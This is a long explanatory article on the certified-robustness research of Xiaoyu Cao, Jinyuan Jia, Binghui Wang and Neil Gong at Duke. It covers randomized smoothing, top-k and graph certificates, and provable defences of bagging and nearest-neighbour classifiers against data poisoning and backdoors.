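# The Certified Robustness Research of Xiaoyu Cao, Jinyuan Jia and the Gong Group at Duke

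## The people, the papers and what a certificate proves

A classifier is a program that learns from examples to assign labels, such as "stop sign" to a photograph. An attacker can often make it assign the wrong label by changing a few pixels of the photograph, a few links in a social network, or a few of the examples it learns from. Researchers in certified robustness, a part of machine learning security, try to prove limits on such attacks. A certificate is a proof that the prediction for a given input stays the same under every attack up to a stated size.

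Between 2019 and 2022 Xiaoyu Cao and Jinyuan Jia, doctoral students of Neil Zhenqiang Gong at Duke University, co-wrote a series of papers that prove certificates for images, graphs, training data and federated learning, in which many devices or organizations train one model without sharing their data. Both had worked with Gong at Iowa State University. Cao and Gong published a first version of the idea there in 2017, without a proof, and Jia's CV lists a master's degree under Gong from 2016 to 2019. Binghui Wang, a coauthor on several of the papers, finished a doctorate at Iowa State in 2019 on graph-based methods for security and privacy, and had joined Duke by the time the first certificate paper appeared.

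Cao and Jia both graduated in 2022. According to the alumni list on Duke University's *Current Group Members*, Cao is a research scientist at Meta, Jia is an assistant professor at Penn State and Wang is an assistant professor at the Illinois Institute of Technology. Jia spent the year between Duke and Penn State as a postdoctoral researcher with Bo Li at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Jia's homepage now lists the security of systems built on large language models first among current interests. Cao and Jia continued to work together after graduating, and dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a 2023 paper by them, Zaixi Zhang and Gong on repairing a federated model after an attack.

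### Why defenses kept breaking

The best-known attack on a trained classifier is the adversarial example, an input altered too slightly for a person to care about but enough to change the predicted label. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, give the example of a small sticker that makes a self-driving car read a stop sign as a yield sign. Researchers proposed many defenses and tested them against existing attacks, but other researchers then broke them. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own confidence scores, with attacks that succeeded every time. Another group argued that the slight rotation and scaling caused by a moving camera would stop adversarial examples from working in the real world, until an attack was developed that worked despite both.

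A defense that withstands ten known attacks may still fail against an eleventh, whose designer can first read the paper describing the defense. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) write in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that with adversarial training, the most successful empirical defense, it is usually impossible to tell whether a given prediction is truly robust or the attack was just too weak. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) still described the decade's research as a cat-and-mouse game.

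A certificate covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, but researchers must decide in advance how to measure an attack. For images the usual measure is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel from black to white, or shift 1,000 pixels by about 8 of 255 brightness levels each. A proof for that budget doesn't establish what happens if the attacker rotates the whole picture.

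Certified accuracy summarizes many certificates in one number, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and certifies at a given attack size. One of Cohen and colleagues' classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, labels 67% of test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 attack size of 0.5. No attack of that size or smaller can push its accuracy below 49%. The other images it labels correctly may also be safe from such attacks, but the proof doesn't cover them.

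Proofs of this kind existed before 2018, but most worked by tracing possible changes through the layers of a network, which became impractical for large networks. Exact methods had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations, the intermediate values a network computes. None of the approximate methods, which need less computation, was feasible on ImageNet. The approach that did scale made no use of the network's internal workings.

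### A vote without a proof

In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, Cao and Gong (2017) first took an image of a handwritten 0, used Carlini and Wagner's attacks to turn it into nine adversarial examples (one for each other digit), and sampled 10,000 random points from a small cube around each. For most of the adversarial examples, the network still labeled a majority of the surrounding points 0, because the attack had moved the image just over a boundary.

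The defense therefore classifies an input by drawing 1,000 random points from the cube around it, running the ordinary network on each, and returning the most common label. A tiny cube around an adversarial example misses the region with the correct label, while a huge cube around a clean image extends into regions with wrong labels. Cao and Gong used the largest cube that didn't lower accuracy on clean validation images. Within that cube, each pixel could change by up to 0.3 for the handwritten digits of MNIST but only 0.02 for the small color photographs of CIFAR-10, with pixel values again running from 0 to 1.

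Accuracy on clean images stayed the same, at 99.4% on MNIST and 90.1% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's targeted attacks, which try to force one particular wrong label, had always succeeded against the plain network but now succeeded at most 19.1% of the time on MNIST and 6.3% on CIFAR-10. However, these attacks were aimed at the plain network. When Cao and Gong tried a version that pushes further past the boundary, it succeeded 100% of the time again, with about 70% more noise on MNIST and twice as much on CIFAR-10. Some of the resulting digits had changed so much that a person could no longer read the original, so the true success rate was somewhat lower. The vote forced attackers to add more noise but didn't guarantee a minimum amount, so region-based classification had the same weakness as the defenses that had already been broken.

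Two papers supplied the missing proof for this kind of voting, which researchers now call randomized smoothing. Lecuyer and colleagues used differential privacy, a theory of how little one record can affect the output of a randomized computation, to prove the first certificate that scaled to ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues then proved, for Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, the largest certificate possible from the vote probabilities alone. They cite Cao and Gong's method among earlier heuristics without guarantees. In the Duke group's first certificate paper, *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Jia, Cao and colleagues credit the 2017 work as the first to propose smoothing with uniform noise.

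### From a vote to a certificate

The group's papers reuse one argument but vary what serves as the noise. The argument requires a base classifier, which is the ordinary model whose outputs count as votes, and label probabilities, which are the chances that the randomized base classifier outputs each label for a given input.

1. Randomize something the attacker can touch, run the base classifier many times and count the labels.
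2. From the counts, work out a lower bound on the probability of the top label and an upper bound on that of the runner-up.
3. Bound how far an attack of a given size can pull the first down and push the second up.
4. Find the largest attack at which the top label still wins.

Most of the mathematical work goes into bounding how far an attack can lower the probability of the top label. The defender knows that this probability is, say, at least 0.90 around the original input, but knows nothing else about the base classifier, which may have millions of parameters. A lemma that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 for a problem about statistical tests gives the lowest value the probability could take around the tampered input.

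The noisy copies of an input form a cloud of points, and tampering with the input shifts the cloud slightly. Points on the trailing edge become rare after the shift, while points on the leading edge become common. The worst base classifier for the defender gives the top label to the points that become rare. The Neyman-Pearson lemma makes this precise. The worst classifier ranks all points by how much likelier they were before the shift than after, and assigns the top label in that order until it covers 90% of the original cloud. No other way of covering that 90% gives the top label less probability after the shift. For the runner-up, the order is reversed, starting with the points that become common.

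With Gaussian noise the ranking depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of the attack, so the worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to that direction. Write σ for the standard deviation of the noise, d for the ℓ2 size of the attack, and Φ for the function that gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a value. If the top label starts with probability at least p, it keeps at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). A runner-up that starts with at most q can rise to no more than Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + d/σ). The two meet at

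d = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

and this is the certified radius, the largest change to the input that provably leaves the prediction intact. Take σ = 0.5, p = 0.90 and just two labels, so that q = 0.10. An attack of size 0.5 leaves the top label with at least 0.61, and only at 0.64 can it sink to one half.

Cohen and colleagues call this radius tight. A certificate is tight if no one can enlarge it without assuming more about the base classifier or the learning algorithm. This radius is tight because the flat-boundary classifier fits everything the defender knows, and its answer changes just beyond the radius. An actual network may be very different and may well withstand larger attacks than the certificate covers. If the base classifier is itself linear, the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary.

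### What the count can and cannot establish

So far the label probabilities have been taken as given, but in practice nobody can compute them exactly for a neural network. Jia and colleagues estimate them by sampling, using 100,000 noisy copies of each image by default, so the estimates are subject to chance.

Suppose there are two labels, the defender draws only ten noisy copies of an image, and the base classifier labels all ten "cat". If its true probability of answering "cat" is exactly one half, there is nothing to certify, but ten cats in a row will still turn up about once in 1,024 tries. The defender would then issue a false certificate. More samples make such a unanimous run rarer for any given probability, but never impossible. The defender therefore chooses in advance how often to tolerate being misled. This tolerance is α, and the guarantee holds with confidence 1 − α.

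The Clopper-Pearson bound turns a count and a chosen α into a lower bound. It is the probability at which a count as high as the observed one, or higher, would occur with chance exactly α. (For v votes out of n this is the α-quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters v and n − v + 1.) With α = 0.001, ten votes out of ten give a lower bound of 0.501, which is barely a majority. Larger samples do much better:

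| Votes for the top label | Lower bound at 99.9% confidence | Certified radius, two labels, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0.501 | 0.001 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.775 | 0.38 |
| 90,000 of 100,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 |

Sampling also limits the radius the method can certify. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the lower bound is about 0.99993, so the certified radius at this noise level can't exceed about 1.9, however robust the classifier is.

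With more than two labels, the runner-up's probability needs its own upper bound. The simplest choice, which Jia and colleagues call BinoCP, is one minus the lower bound on the top label's probability. This can be very loose. If there are ten labels, and the top label gets 48,000 of 100,000 votes and the runner-up 20,000, BinoCP bounds the runner-up's probability at about 0.52. That is higher than the top label's 0.48, so BinoCP certifies nothing, even though the top label has more than twice as many votes as the runner-up.

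The group's alternative, SimuEM, applies the Clopper-Pearson method to every label separately. Each additional bound adds a chance of error, so the Bonferroni correction divides the tolerance among them. If each of c bounds fails with probability at most α/c, the chance that any of them fails is at most α. On ImageNet, with its 1,000 labels and α = 0.001, each bound may fail with probability at most one in a million. In the example with ten labels, the top label's lower bound is about 0.474 and the runner-up's upper bound about 0.205, which certifies a radius of about 0.19, whereas BinoCP could not certify any. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, SimuEM did better at small radii and BinoCP at large ones. A large radius needs a top label so dominant that the leftover probability is already a good estimate for the runner-up, and then SimuEM's stricter tolerance only reduces the radius it can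 certify.

They had considered and rejected two textbook methods for bounding many probabilities at once. Goodman's method assumes that every label gets at least five votes, but on ImageNet many labels get almost none. Sison and Glaz's method reaches the stated confidence only approximately, and a proof requires at least that confidence.

The prediction procedure abstains when the vote is too close. If 100 votes split 55 to 45, for example, it gives no answer, because a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. The certification procedure abstains when its bounds leave no positive radius. Under Jia and colleagues' guarantee, the chance that a run of the certification procedure returns a wrong radius is at most α, counting all runs, including those that abstain. Among the runs that do return a radius, the share of wrong ones can be higher. In the example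 with the ten cats, where there was nothing to certify, every certificate would be false, and α only limits how often one appears. The limit applies to each input separately, so someone who certifies 1,000 images at α = 0.001 should be prepared for a false certificate. For the same reason, the certified accuracies in these experiments are approximate, though the correction is negligible when α is small.

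Gong's lecture slides, *Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, list two limitations of randomized smoothing, which are that the guarantee is probabilistic and that classifying one input takes many predictions. Randomizing the training data instead of the input takes even more computation, because each vote requires training a model. One variant of *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) avoids the probabilistic guarantee by sorting the participants into a fixed set of groups and counting every vote, which leaves nothing to estimate.

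### Who led what

The group's main papers on certificates, by year of first release, are these:

| Year | First author | Subject | What is randomized | What the certificate limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Jia | Top-k predictions (the k likeliest labels) | Pixels of the input | Size of the change to the input |
| 2020 | Jia | Community detection in graphs | Links in the graph | Links added or removed |
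| 2020 | Wang | Backdoor attacks | Training data and test input | Size of the change to both |
| 2020 | Jia | Bagging (models trained on random subsamples) | Choice of training examples | Training examples altered, added or removed |
| 2020 | Wang | Graph neural networks | Links in the graph | Links added or removed |
| 2020 | Jia | Nearest neighbors | Nothing; the closest training examples vote | Training examples altered, added or removed |
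| 2021 | Cao | Ensemble federated learning | Choice of clients | Malicious clients |
| 2022 | Cao | FLCert | Grouping of clients, random or fixed | Malicious clients |

Jia led the papers on top-k predictions, community detection, bagging and nearest neighbors, Wang led those on graph neural networks and backdoors, and Cao led those on federated learning. Cao, Jia and Gong are authors on all of them. Author order shows who led a paper, but not who proved the theorem or ran the experiments.

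Cao's dissertation supports the reading, but Jia's complicates it. *Secure Federated Learning* (Cao, 2022) is entirely about federated learning. It covers a family of attacks, an empirical defense named FLTrust, and then FLCert, which Cao presents as a way out of the arms race because tests of FLTrust cannot guarantee anything about future attacks. *Privacy Protection via Adversarial Examples* (Jia, 2022) is mostly about using adversarial examples for defense, by making small changes to people's public data or to a model's confidence scores so that classifiers used to infer private information give wrong results. It discusses certificates only briefly at the end, although Jia is first author on half the papers in the table.

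## Noise added to inputs and graphs

Cohen and colleagues' radius applies only to the single most likely label, but many services return several. A photo-tagging service may suggest five tags, and a user loses little if the right one is third. In the group's first certificate paper, Jia and colleagues therefore worked out how much an attacker must change an image before a chosen label, usually the correct one, drops out of the k most likely. The group then moved to graphs, where Gaussian noise makes no sense and the defense needs another kind of randomness.

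### Keeping a label in the top k

To push a label out of the top k, an attacker has to make k other labels more probable than it at the same time. Label probabilities add up to one, so raising one of these labels leaves less probability for the others, and raising two above the original label can take a larger attack than raising one.

The proof therefore bounds rival labels in groups. For any t of the k strongest rivals, the chance that the base classifier outputs one of them is a single probability, so the Neyman-Pearson lemma limits how far an attack can raise it, just as it does for a lone runner-up. If the t rivals have a total probability of at most q_t before the attack, an attack of size d can raise that total to no more than Φ(Φ⁻¹(q_t) + d/σ). The least likely of the t rivals then has a probability of at most 1/t of this bound. As long as the protected label's probability is higher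 than that, at least one of the k rivals remains below it, and the label stays in the top k.

The defender is free to use whichever t gives the best guarantee. For each t, the best group consists of the t weakest among the k strongest rivals, because its total is smallest. With p as the lower bound on the protected label's probability, the certified radius R solves

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) = min over t = 1, …, k of Φ(Φ⁻¹(q_t) + R/σ) / t.

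When k = 1, there is only one rival, so t must be 1. The equation becomes Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) + R/σ, and solving for R gives Cohen and colleagues' radius.

Suppose σ = 0.5, the correct label has probability 0.4 and two rivals have 0.3 each. The top-1 radius is about 0.068. An attack of that size can bring the correct label and one rival both to 0.349. This leaves only about 0.302 for the other rival, so the correct label is still in the top two. To push it out, the attacker must bring all three labels to one third, which takes an attack of about 0.089, the top-2 radius.

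R has no closed formula when t is greater than 1, so Jia and colleagues solve for each t by binary search, to within 0.00001, and keep the largest solution. They also prove that the radius is tight, meaning that any larger attack defeats some base classifier that fits the estimated bounds, as long as those bounds allow probabilities that add up to one.

For the experiments they took Cohen and colleagues' pretrained networks, so nothing about the training was new, and used σ = 0.5 with the usual 100,000 noisy copies per image. At an ℓ2 attack size of 0.5, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 46.6% for top-1, 57.8% for top-3 and 62.8% for top-5. On CIFAR-10 it was 45.2% for top-1, 58.8% for top-2 and 67.2% for top-3. (The 49% quoted earlier for Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet came from a network with half as much noise.)

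Some of the gain from a larger k comes from the task getting easier. Three random CIFAR-10 labels out of ten include the right one 30% of the time, whereas five random ImageNet labels include it 0.5% of the time, so the ImageNet result is more impressive. The gaps between top-1, top-3 and top-5 accuracy stayed about as wide under attack on ImageNet, but narrowed on CIFAR-10 as the attack grew. The certificate doesn't cover the order of the labels within the top k, though that order matters for a search engine. Jia and colleagues left ranking to future work.

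An ℓ2 budget also fits some attacks badly. A small sticker on a sign changes a few pixels completely and leaves the rest alone, so the natural measure is the ℓ0 norm, the number of pixels changed. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2022) extended the result to this norm in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*. Each vote uses a random selection of pixels and blanks out the others, so an attacker who changes five pixels affects only the votes whose selection includes at least one of them. On ImageNet, they report a certified top-3 accuracy of 69.2% against an attacker who can change any five pixels arbitrarily.

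### Flipping links at random

A graph consists of nodes and the links between them, such as people and their friendships. Each pair of nodes is either linked or not, which a computer stores as 1 or 0. Gaussian noise would turn a 1 into a value such as 0.83, which represents neither a link nor the absence of one.

In its graph papers, the group instead flips links at random. Each pair of nodes keeps its status, linked or unlinked, with probability β and switches with probability 1 − β. The size of an attack is the number of pairs whose status the attacker changes.

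From here the argument runs as it does for images. The defender ranks all possible noisy graphs by how much likelier they are to come from the original graph than from the tampered one. Pairs that the attacker leaves alone behave the same either way, so only the changed pairs affect the ranking. Take β = 0.7 and a label with probability 0.90, and let the attacker change one link. In 70% of noisy copies of the original graph, that pair has its original status. In copies of the tampered graph, the share is only 30%. The worst base classifier gives the label to all of these graphs and takes the missing 0.20 from the rest, whose share grows from 0.30 to 0.70 under attack. The label keeps

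0.30 + 0.20 · (0.70 / 0.30) ≈ 0.77.

The same calculation gives 0.50 for two changed links, which is a tie, so the certificate covers only one changed link. For a label that starts at 0.95, the certificate covers four changed links.

Sampling also limits how many changed links these certificates can cover. Both graph papers use β = 0.7, α = 0.001 and 10,000 noisy graphs by default. With these settings, even a unanimous vote on a yes-or-no question certifies robustness to at most 14 changed links.

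### Communities that an attacker cannot split or merge

The first application was community detection, which sorts the nodes of a graph into groups with many links inside and few between them. An attacker may want to split people who belong together into different groups, or to merge people who don't. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Community Detection against Adversarial Structural Perturbation via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a limit on both attacks. (Jia and Wang share first authorship equally.)

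A community detection method partitions the whole graph, and votes over partitions would be hard to count. The group instead counted yes-or-no votes on whether the method puts a given set of nodes in one community. If most noisy graphs give "yes", the certificate limits splitting attacks, and if most give "no", it limits merging attacks. The proof works for any community detection method, and the bound is tight.

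They tested it with the Louvain method on three networks. Email has 1,005 members of a research institution in 42 departments, DBLP has 317,080 computer scientists linked by joint papers, and Amazon has 334,863 products linked when customers often buy them together. Larger sets of nodes were harder to protect from splitting, because all the members have to stay together. Larger sets were easier to protect from merging, because the attack fails if even one member is in a different community. A higher β gave better results without an attack, but certified accuracy fell faster as the attack grew.

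The attacker in these tests was weak. For each network, Jia and colleagues picked 100 nodes at random and let the attacker change only the links among them. Those nodes form 4,950 pairs, out of about 50 billion in DBLP, and in a network that large the two nodes under attack will hardly ever be among the 100. The experiments don't measure the more realistic threat of a spammer who befriends the targets directly.

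Jia and colleagues point out two limits of their work. First, if an attacker adds and removes enough links, the true communities change, and a method that still gives the old result is wrong. A larger certificate is therefore not always better, and they leave open how large it should be for a given application. Second, their method gives results only for chosen sets of nodes and does not produce a list of communities. They suggest building one by starting from a random node and adding others that usually fall in the same community, but they expect the list to be less accurate than the original community detection method's.

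### Labels for nodes and whole graphs

Graph neural networks learn to label nodes or entire graphs from the links and each node's features. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, extended the link-flipping certificate from two answers to any number of labels. The top label's lowest possible probability must now stay above the runner-up's highest. Wang and Jia's team estimates both labels' probabilities with SimuEM, from the top-k paper, and again proves the bound tight. The theorem holds for any classifier with binary inputs.

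For node labels they used three citation networks, Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, in which the nodes are documents and the features are the words they contain. The attacker could change only the links of the document under attack. For whole graphs they used chemical compounds (MUTAG), proteins, and networks of actors who appeared in the same films. With 50,000 noisy graphs per prediction, the certified accuracies were:

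| Links the attacker can change | Cora (document topic, 7 labels) | MUTAG (causes mutations or not) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 50% | 45% |
| 15 | 49% | 40% |

These results are weaker than they look. MUTAG has two labels, so a program that ignores the compound and always gives the more common label is right at least half the time. No attack can change its answer, so its certified accuracy is at least 50% at every attack size, which is higher than any figure in the MUTAG column. A typical MUTAG compound also has only about 18 nodes, so changing fifteen links would produce a different compound, and its true label might well be different too.

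On Cora the comparison is closer. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2018) reports an accuracy of 55.1% for a network that uses only the words of each document and ignores citations, and 81.5% for the graph convolutional network that Wang and colleagues also smoothed. Because the first network ignores links, its certified accuracy stays at 55.1% however many of them an attacker changes. The smoothed network does no better than that at five changed links and somewhat worse at fifteen, though the comparison is rough because the test documents differ.

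This happens because the noise adds far more false links than a document has real ones. A Cora document has about four citation links on average and some 2,700 documents it isn't linked to. At β = 0.7, the flips remove about one of its real links and add around 800 false ones. Wang and colleagues observed that in the extreme case, β = 0.5, the noisy links are random, so the classifier can rely only on node features and certified accuracy doesn't change with the size of the attack.

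### Noise for sparse graphs

*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) raised this objection to every earlier certificate for discrete data, including the one for community detection. Even a flip rate of 1% adds about 28 random links per node to Cora-ML, a version of the citation network whose nodes average six links. A lower rate would preserve the graph but make the certificates too small to be useful.

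Their remedy is to use two rates, one for deleting existing links and one for adding new ones. A defender can delete 40% of the links in a sparse graph without adding many, and the graph keeps much of its structure. The certificate then has two sizes as well, one for links the attacker adds and one for links the attacker deletes. The same method works for node features, where a 1 means that a document contains a given word. For those, the average certificate per node was:

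| Chance of deleting a 1 | Chance of adding a 1 | Deletions certified | Additions certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 60% | 1% | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 80% | 1% | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| 80% | 0% | 18.66 | 2.14 |

Bojchevski and colleagues also made the calculation much faster. The Duke papers sort the noisy graphs into 2n + 1 groups for n pairs of nodes. Bojchevski and colleagues needed only r + 1 groups for an attack that changes r pairs, however large the graph is, because only the changed pairs matter. On ImageNet photographs with 256 brightness levels per pixel, their method computed certificates in 2.5 milliseconds, while an earlier method by Guang-He Lee and colleagues took four days.

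The Duke certificate for graph neural networks is the special case in which the two rates are equal. Wang and colleagues accept this, but note that their tightness proof covers the special case, while Bojchevski and colleagues gave no formal proof for more than two labels. The proof is a real theoretical contribution, but the two-rate version is the better choice for sparse graphs. Even with that version, Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of the models they tested was really robust. Added links were the hardest attack to certify against, because an attacker can easily outnumber a node's few real neighbors.

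More recent graph certificates use deterministic methods instead of random flips. *GNNCert*, by Xia, Yang and colleagues including Wang and Jia (2024), assigns every link to one of several subgraphs by a fixed rule, then classifies each subgraph and counts the votes. A changed link alters one subgraph and therefore at most one vote, so the certificate follows from counting and holds with certainty. *AGNNCert*, by Jiate Li and Binghui Wang (2025), extends this approach to attackers who change links, nodes and features together.

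### Tight bounds and small radii

The broadest comparison of methods for images is *SoK*, a survey by Li, Xie and Li (2020) with a leaderboard that runs to August 2022. Randomized smoothing was still the only approach in the comparison that certified anything on ImageNet, where the best published results were about 45% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 attack size of 1.0 and 30.4% at 2.0. The leaderboard ranks single-label image classifiers, so it compares the Duke papers' family of methods with others but does not rank the papers' top-k or graph results.

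Much of the later progress has come from better base classifiers. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) kept Cohen and colleagues' formula for the radius but ran each noisy image through an off-the-shelf denoising model before classifying it. They certified 71% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet at an attack size of 0.5, higher than the 62.8% that Jia and colleagues had certified for top-5. The top-k theorem accepts any base classifier, so the same denoiser should raise top-k results as well.

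Better classifiers don't help much if the attacker can change every pixel slightly. Li and colleagues convert an ℓ2 radius into a limit per pixel value by dividing it by the square root of the number of values in the image. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so a radius of 0.5 covers changes of about 0.0013 per value, a third of one brightness level out of 255. They cite proofs that no method using only the vote probabilities can do well against such attacks when images are large, so even a tight certificate can be very small. Using more information, such as how quickly the probabilities change near the input, has so far brought clear gains only against attacks measured by the sum of all pixel changes.

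In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) doubt that even a large certificate amounts to security. A certificate gives a distance within which the prediction can't change, whether or not the prediction is right. If an attacker has already altered an image, the classifier may certify the wrong label. Researchers avoid this problem on benchmarks because they know the true labels and count only correct predictions, but someone who runs a deployed system doesn't have those labels. Cullen and colleagues warn that "guaranteed" robustness could become security theater if users take it as a reason to drop other precautions. They support this with an analogy to differential privacy, where companies can use a guarantee as advertising, rather than with a study of people who use certified models.

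The objection is right about what a certificate proves, but it understates the value of a large one. If the certificate around an altered image is larger than the attack, the original image lies inside the certified region and gets the same label. The attack therefore didn't change the label, and any mistake is the classifier's own. Bojchevski and colleagues use this reasoning for graphs that an attacker may have tampered with before the defender saw them. It requires a known limit on the attack and a certificate at least that large. Cullen and colleagues accept the reasoning when the limit is known, but add that real attackers can choose a kind of change that the certificate doesn't measure, such as a rotation. They also advise showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model, because an attacker who sees one learns which nearby inputs aren't worth trying.

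## Votes over training data: bagging and nearest neighbors

The certificates described so far protect a trained model from someone who tampers with its input. An attacker can also corrupt the examples the model learns from, which is called data poisoning. It threatens any model that trains on data from its users. In one form, the backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small pattern called a trigger to some training images and relabels them. The model learns to connect the trigger with the new label, so it works normally on clean images but gives the attacker's label to any image that carries the trigger.

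### Noise on the whole training set

The group first tried adding noise again. In *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) treated training and prediction as a single function that takes the entire training set and a test image and outputs a label. Randomized smoothing works for any function, including this one. For each vote, the defender adds random noise to the training pixels, the training labels and the test image, trains a new network on the noisy training data, and uses it to classify the noisy test image. The certificate covers attacks that change up to a certain total number of pixels and labels across the training and test data.

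They tried this on 100 training images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, reduced to pure black and white. Each pixel and label kept its value with probability 0.9, and 10,000 small networks voted. Certified accuracy was 36% at two changed values, lower than the roughly 50% a program would get by always answering "1". An ordinary backdoor takes at least three changes (the trigger pixel and the label in one training image, and the trigger pixel in the test image), so a guarantee for two changes doesn't cover it.

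At this noise level, even a unanimous vote of 10,000 networks can't certify a prediction against three changes. More noise would raise that limit, but the noise already flips about 7,900 of the 79,284 values involved, and networks learn less from noisier images. Wang and colleagues presented the work as a feasibility study and concluded that existing smoothing methods had limited effectiveness against backdoors.

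### Subsamples that miss the poison

An attacker who can corrupt a training image can usually change every pixel of it, so it makes more sense to count corrupted examples than corrupted pixels. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) took this approach in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*. Bagging (bootstrap aggregating), a method from 1996, trains many models on random subsamples of the training data and takes a majority vote. Other researchers had proposed it as a defense against poisoning in 2011, but without a proof.

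Each model trains on a subsample of s examples, drawn at random with replacement from the n training examples. If s is small, most subsamples contain no poisoned examples, so the models trained on them vote as they would have without an attack.

Suppose the attacker modifies r examples. One random draw misses all of them with probability 1 − r/n, so a whole subsample misses them with probability (1 − r/n)^s. Write m = 1 − (1 − r/n)^s for the chance that a subsample contains at least one. In the worst case, all of those subsamples produced votes for the top label before the attack and produce votes for the runner-up after it. The top label then loses m and the runner-up gains m. With p as the lower bound on the top label's probability and q as the upper bound on the runner-up's, the prediction is safe as long as

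p − q > 2m.

Solving for r gives the certified poisoning size, the largest number of poisoned training examples that provably leaves the prediction intact. For an attacker who only modifies examples, it is

r* = ⌈n · (1 − (1 − (p − q)/2)^(1/s)) − 1⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. (The published formula also has two rounding terms, which are far too small to matter here.)

For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, with s = 100, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the formula gives 305. With 305 modified images, about 39.9% of subsamples contain at least one of them, so the top label keeps at least 0.501 and the runner-up gets at most 0.499. One more modified image reverses the order of these bounds.

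The full theorem also covers attackers who add or remove examples, which changes the size of the training set from n to some n′. The certified poisoning size is then the largest r for which

(n′/n)^s − 2 · ((max(n, n′) − r)/n)^s + 1 < p − q

holds for every n′ from n − r to n + r. In the example, an attacker who only adds images needs more than 353 of them, and one who only removes images needs more than 957. Removal is the weakest attack because it puts nothing harmful into the subsamples. Modifying an example amounts to removing one and adding another, and in Jia and colleagues' experiments an attacker free to combine all three did no more damage than one who only modified.

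They also prove that the certificate is tight under mild conditions on p and q. The learning algorithm that attains the worst case changes its vote whenever even one of its 100 training examples is poisoned, and few real networks are that fragile.

The choice of s is a trade-off. At the same probabilities, s = 30 would certify 1,013 modified images and s = 500 only 61. But a network trained on 30 images makes more mistakes than one trained on 500, which narrows the gap between p and q.

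In the experiments, the same 1,000 networks voted on all 10,000 test images. Jia and colleagues used SimuEM to estimate the label probabilities and divided the error tolerance among the test images, so that all the certificates hold simultaneously with 99.9% confidence. On MNIST with s = 100, certified accuracy was 91.1% at 100 poisoned training examples, or one in 600. With these settings, even a unanimous vote certifies a prediction against no more than about 390 poisoned examples.

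They compared bagging with three earlier methods on the digits 1 and 7, using 13,007 training images and s = 50. At 50 poisoned examples, bagging had a certified accuracy of 96.95%, and the other methods had a certified accuracy of 0. One of the three trains models with differential privacy, and the other two, including the group's own backdoor defense, add noise to the data and become identical when extended to this task. The comparison puts the noise methods at a disadvantage because they certify against changes to individual values rather than whole images. An image and its label make up 785 values, so covering 50 poisoned images would require a certificate for 39,250 changed values. Bagging was also faster, because each network trains on 50 images instead of all 13,007.

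On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose considerably when the base models classified features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, because a model can learn more from 100 examples when it starts with useful visual features. The guarantee then holds only if nobody poisoned the pretrained network.

At about the same time, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed Deep Partition Aggregation, which splits the training data into disjoint parts and trains one model on each. A hash function turns each example into an effectively arbitrary number, which determines its part. Adding or removing an example affects one model. Modifying an example can affect two, because its hash may change and move it to another part. As with GNNCert, the guarantee follows from counting votes and is certain, but it requires deterministic training, whereas the bagging theorem also allows randomized training.

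### Neighbors as voters

Nearest-neighbor classifiers are older than either method and need no trained models to produce votes. They label an input by a majority vote among the most similar training examples. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020) proved certificates for two versions in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*. In kNN, a fixed number of the closest examples vote (5,000 by default in their experiments). In rNN, every example within a fixed distance votes.

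A poisoned example can at worst turn one vote for the top label into a vote for the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the top label has v votes and the runner-up w, and ties go to the runner-up, the certified poisoning size is

⌈(v − w)/2⌉ − 1.

(If ties go to the top label, v − w + 1 replaces v − w.) With 3,200 votes against 1,000, no set of 1,099 poisoned examples can change the prediction. This guarantee holds with certainty, as Deep Partition Aggregation's does.

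Jia and colleagues attribute kNN's advantage over the other methods partly to the fact that a poisoned example corrupts several models in bagging and up to two in Deep Partition Aggregation. The share of votes affected is a fairer measure, since the methods have different numbers of voters. In their MNIST comparison, one modified example could change 0.02% of the votes in kNN. It affected about 0.033% of the subsamples in bagging, with s = 20, and up to 0.08% of the models in Deep Partition Aggregation, with 2,500 parts. By this measure, kNN's advantage over bagging is modest.

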